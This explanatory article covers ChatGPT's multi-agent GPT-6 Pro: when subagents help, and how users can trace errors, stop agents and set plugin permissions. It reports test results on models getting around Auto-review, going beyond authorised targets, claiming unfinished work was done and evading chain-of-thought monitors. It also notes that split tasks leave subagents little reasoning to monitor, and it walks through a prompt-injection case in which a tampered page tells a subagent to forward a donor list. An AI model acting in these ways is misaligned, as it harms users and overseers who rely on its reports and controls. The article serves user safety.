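None of these experiments used GPT-6 Pro, and only OpenAI's scores come from a multi-agent system available in ChatGPT. The other results mainly help predict which kinds of request are likely to benefit from several agents.

The evidence for using several agents is strongest for research across many separate sources. A comparison of parental leave in four countries resembles the financial tasks and research reports, on which teams of agents did well. The benefit will probably be smaller than the financial results suggest, because Astra is much stronger than the models in the financial study. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE improved the research reports by only 3 points.

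Everyday requests with several different parts may gain more. Someone planning a conference might need a venue, train times and a budget. Separate agents can work on these, but the lead agent then has to make them fit together. Requests to act through plugins are less promising. The closest evidence is the set of office tasks with 16 tools, where a lead agent made almost no difference.

For a hard question that can't be divided, such as a proof, the evidence favours one long line of reasoning or several independent attempts. It is unclear whether several agents are better at programming, because the newest results conflict. A team should be better suited to reviewing separate parts of a program than to writing a program whose parts all depend on each other.

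The experiments provide little evidence about writing, apart from the research reports. Those were scored on a checklist drawn from experts' reports, which gives credit for covering the right points. Several agents can help with that by finding more material. None of the tests measured whether a speech or a letter is more persuasive after four agents have contributed to it.

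## Following, checking and controlling the agents

A person who gives a task to several agents may want to follow their progress, check their work, and stop them if it's wrong. OpenAI's October update mostly helps users follow progress, through the progress display and the completed tasks they can open. The completed tasks also give users some material for checking the answer. In its release notes, OpenAI announced no new way to stop an agent or change its instructions.

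Watching the agents can reveal a badly divided task before the answer arrives. For example, the charity's manager might ask for a comparison of three suppliers and see an agent researching a fourth. But progress is a poor guide to quality, because an agent may finish quickly either by finding the right page at once or by skipping half the proposal.

### What the record of an agent's work includes

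OpenAI hasn't described what users see when they open a completed task, which could be anything from a full list of searches and files to a short summary. The manager can check a price much faster if the record links to the page the price came from.

For developers, OpenAI documents the records in more detail, and they differ between its two products with subagents:

| Information | Multi-agent beta | Agents API |
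|---|---|---|
| Which agent took an action | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the assignments | Encrypted in OpenAI's example | Sometimes missing |
| Messages between agents | Encrypted | Included when available |
| Summaries of the model's reasoning | Not supported | Not mentioned in the guide to subagents |

In the beta, a developer can see that the root agent started a subagent for Birch, that this subagent used one of the developer's tools, and that it then sent the root a message. OpenAI encrypts the message, so the developer's program can store it and send it back but can't read it. The developer knows that a report arrived but can't tell whether it already contained a wrong price. Some of a subagent's output may be readable, because OpenAI's sample program prints text from subagents, labeled with each agent's name.

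A reasoning summary is a short, readable account of how the model thought about a problem. Without one, the developer might see that Birch's subagent looked up a price list, but not why it chose one price over another.

Developers can see more through the Agents API. They can inspect each subagent's saved history, although OpenAI warns that the live event stream is not a full transcript of what the agents told each other. They can also look up which agent ran a particular command, so if a file disappears from the agents' shared folder, they can find out which one deleted it.

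These limits may not apply to Chat. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI could show its users text that it encrypts for developers, or it could show them less than developers see.

Even a complete record can't show whether an agent understood a document it opened or missed something in it. If Cedar's subagent misses the £5,000 cancellation fee, the record will show only that it opened Cedar's proposal. The manager has to read the proposal herself or ask about fees specifically to find the fee.

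A record of an action also doesn't prove that the action worked. For plugins that trade assets, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* tells users to check the provider's own receipt, because neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT establishes that the trade went through. It makes sense to check ordinary tasks the same way, for example by looking in the sent folder when an agent reports that it sent an email.

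### Tracing one wrong figure

Suppose the manager gives the supplier comparison to GPT-6 Pro, and the answer recommends Birch at £51,000, ahead of Alder at £54,000 and Cedar at £60,000. Birch should cost £57,000. Its website lists a price of £2,500 for moving up to 10,000 old records and £7,500 for moving more. The charity has 40,000 records, but the subagent researching Birch used the lower price.

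The final answer looks fine, since the arithmetic is correct and the price really is on Birch's website. To find the mistake, the manager has to work backwards:

1. She asks how the £51,000 breaks down. It consists of £48,000 from the proposal and £3,000 for moving the records, including tax.
2. She opens the completed task for Birch and finds the source of the £3,000, if the task shows it. Otherwise she has to ask ChatGPT for the source or search Birch's website herself.
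3. She opens the price list and sees that the lower price stops at 10,000 records.
4. She compares this with the number of records in the charity's current database.

She can open the subagent's work to see the price list, but she also needs a fact about her own organisation that may not appear anywhere in Birch's task.

If the task shows the assignment, she should read that too. The subagent may have received the record count of 40,000 and still picked the wrong price, in which case only Birch's figure needs correcting. But if the lead agent never passed on the count, the other two subagents didn't have it either, and any of their prices that depend on it could also be wrong.

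Checking takes longer as the number of agents grows, because the agents work in parallel but the manager checks their findings one at a time. If three subagents each return four findings and she needs 90 seconds to trace each finding, checking everything takes 18 minutes. With nine suppliers and nine subagents, it takes 54 minutes.

Checking the findings can use up much of the time that parallel agents save. In the earlier example with four 6-minute parts, four subagents cut the task from 29 minutes to 11. Suppose they return 16 findings, which take the user 24 minutes to check however the system divides the work. The whole job then takes 53 minutes with one agent and 35 with four, so using four agents makes it 1.5 times as fast rather than 2.6 times.

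Few people will check everything. If one of the 12 findings is wrong and the manager checks three at random, she has a 25% chance of catching the error. If there are 36 findings and she still checks three, the chance falls to 8%.

She can do better by checking the figures that decide the recommendation. Birch beats Alder by £3,000, so the figures to check are Birch's basic price, its charge for moving the records, and Alder's total. Checking them takes less than five minutes and would catch this mistake, but it might miss a cost that all the reports left out.

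Asking for sources in the original request makes this much easier. She could ask for the source of every price, any conditions on it, and the numbers behind each total. If the answer included the words "up to 10,000 records", she could spot the problem without opening any of the agents' work.

### Stopping or redirecting the agents

ChatGPT on the web has a Stop button, so GPT-6 Pro users can presumably end the whole response, but the display may not show whether the work has really ended. In a forum thread from May, *ChatGPT web stuck on “Thinking” after Stop* (2026), a Plus subscriber described a conversation that stayed in its thinking state indefinitely even though the browser had sent the stop command. This was one person's report, months before the October update. Still, anyone who stops GPT-6 Pro to prevent an agent's unwanted action may want to check the connected account as well.

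Stopping also can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. When several agents are working, the user may not notice a problem with one until another has acted.

It's less clear whether users can redirect GPT-6 Pro while it works, as they could with earlier Pro models. In November 2025, TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* described an "Update" button that let people add information while GPT-5 Pro was preparing an answer, without starting over. In June 2026, OpenAI still told users of GPT-5.5 Pro that they could add instructions while the model was thinking.

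By late October, OpenAI had rewritten that help page to cover GPT-6 Pro, and the page no longer mentioned adding instructions. OpenAI may have removed the feature or only the sentence about it. OpenAI gives developers an example in which a user adds instructions to a GPT-6 Astra response that is already running, so the underlying model can work this way.

If redirection works in Chat, the new instruction probably goes to the lead agent, which would have to pass it on. Suppose Cedar withdraws its offer while the agents are working, and the manager tells them to ignore Cedar. In the multi-agent beta, the lead agent could interrupt the subagent handling Cedar and let the other two continue. OpenAI hasn't documented a way for GPT-6 Pro users to interrupt a single subagent directly.

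OpenAI documents more user control in Work than in Chat. In Work, users can change a task's direction and approve important actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, updated in early December, describes Chat as the place for quick conversational help and doesn't document the same controls there.

For someone with 15 Pro messages a month, stopping a request and starting again could use two of them. OpenAI doesn't specify on its models help page whether a stopped request counts towards the limit, so it makes sense to settle the scope of a large request before sending it, for example by asking a non-Pro model to suggest how to divide the work.

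### Approving what agents do through plugins

OpenAI gives users of Chat much more control over plugins than over the agents themselves. In its guidance for administrators, OpenAI says that app permissions apply to ChatGPT conversations. It mentions a separate system for Workspace Agents, which organisations build for their staff, but mentions none for the agents in GPT-6 Pro. So the ordinary permissions probably cover everything those agents do through plugins.

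OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing in the connected app |
| Allow read actions | Read information, but not change it |
| Allow low-risk actions | Take actions that ChatGPT treats as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Take any supported action |

"Allow low-risk actions" is the default, and "Allow all actions" is available only for some individual apps and accounts. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending a message or invitation, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and buying something. ChatGPT may refuse some actions outright instead of asking.

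When ChatGPT asks for permission, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can decline the action or allow it once. Depending on the account, the card may also offer to allow future low-risk actions, or all supported actions, without asking again. Members of managed workspaces don't get the option to always allow an action.

With several agents, a card may not give the user enough information. OpenAI tells users to review the app, the account and the action, but doesn't say whether the card identifies the agent making the request or gives the reason for it. Suppose two agents each propose a meeting on Tuesday at 10 with a different supplier. Each request looks reasonable by itself, and the manager would notice the clash only if she remembered the first card when the second appeared.

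A saved permission applies to the connected account. If the manager allows future low-risk actions because she trusts what one agent is doing, the other agents can presumably also take them through that account. "Allow once" is safer when a request involves several agents.

OpenAI hasn't explained whether the other agents continue while one waits for approval. If the lead agent needs every report before it can answer, one unanswered approval request could hold up the whole response. For example, a manager might start a long task, go to lunch, and return to find it stalled because an agent needs permission to read her calendar.

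"Always ask" reduces the risk but could produce a lot of cards when several agents read from the same mailbox, and people who see too many may start approving them without looking. "Allow read actions" is a reasonable compromise for research because it lets the agents look things up freely but requires them to ask before they change anything.

Many people seem to prefer being asked less often. When OpenAI changed the default for new connections to ChatGPT's health plugin in September, it reported that more than 70% of the plugin's users already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. That figure reflects convenience with one kind of data and doesn't measure how carefully people read the cards they do get.

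Administrators can also turn off individual actions in some apps, for example so that agents can read a company's files but not edit them. Changing a permission leaves the app connected, so the user has to disconnect the account to cut off ChatGPT's access completely.

### When an agent reads a malicious page

Approvals matter partly because an agent can come across text written to mislead it. A web page, email or shared document can contain instructions addressed to AI systems, sometimes hidden from human readers. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the model treats such text as an instruction from the user rather than as material to read.

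Suppose someone has tampered with a review site that Cedar's subagent reads, adding an instruction to forward the charity's donor list to an outside address. If the subagent has the same access to the charity's email as the lead agent and follows the instruction, it could try to send the list itself.

The subagent could also repeat the instruction, or a false claim from the page, in its report as though it were a finding. The lead agent has not seen the page, so it has less evidence that something is wrong. It might act on the instruction or include it in another subagent's assignment.

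Separate contexts give some protection. The subagents for Alder and Birch never read the tampered page, so they are affected only if the lead agent or Cedar's subagent sends them something from it. A single agent would have the page in its context for the rest of the task.

The risk of an agent being misled by a web page probably depends more on how many pages the agents read than on how many agents there are. If one page in 1,000 misleads an agent, the risk is about 4% for 40 pages and 8% for 80, whether one agent reads them or four. But teams often follow more leads than a single agent would, so they may read more misleading pages.

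Limiting agents to reading doesn't remove all the danger. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use relevant information from connected apps when it writes web search queries. This is often useful, for example when a user asks for hotels near a meeting in their calendar. But information can also leave a private account this way without anyone sending an email, so a malicious page that influenced an agent's searches could expose some of it.

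The most reliable precaution is to keep private accounts away from research on unfamiliar websites. By default, a temporary chat can't use plugins, though in August OpenAI added a version that can. If GPT-6 Pro is available in temporary chats, the manager could research the suppliers in one and use a separate conversation for anything that involves donor data.

### OpenAI's safeguards and how well they work

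OpenAI also relies on training and automated checks. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that, across its alignment tests, the model tended to break security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show how well Astra resists prompt injection in particular. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concluded that the GPT-5.6 models had improved against direct attacks, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own message. For indirect attacks, where the instruction is hidden in material the agent reads, security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

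The indirect kind is the relevant one for research with subagents. TechRepublic recommends that a person always approve payments, data exports, access changes and anything destructive. ChatGPT's permission settings cover much the same list, unless the user has chosen to allow all actions.

Work has a safeguard called Auto-review. According to *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI's most advanced models review important actions involving connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. Codex also has Auto-review. OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-6 Pro in Chat uses it.

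A safeguard like this helps only if the agents don't try to get around it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* summarises a simulation in which OpenAI tested its models on more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks. Astra never tried to get around Auto-review, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also set off about half as many serious warnings and was much less likely to claim to have finished work when it hadn't. That last result is encouraging for anyone who relies on agents' reports, although it comes from programming tasks.

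In another test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra will never overstep. A model that oversteps in 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without overstepping.

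Astra also came with extra monitoring for cases where agents may have misunderstood the user. When the monitoring detects one, OpenAI may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide what to do. This probably applies to GPT-6 Pro, since it runs on Astra. Because OpenAI pauses the conversation, one agent's mistake would presumably halt the others too.

Some of OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Astra raises a new concern because OpenAI found that models of its class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told the model to try. OpenAI saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

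That limit is less reassuring for a system that divides its work, because the lead agent can split a difficult question into simple parts. A subagent that only has to copy a price from a web page may write very little reasoning for a monitor to read.
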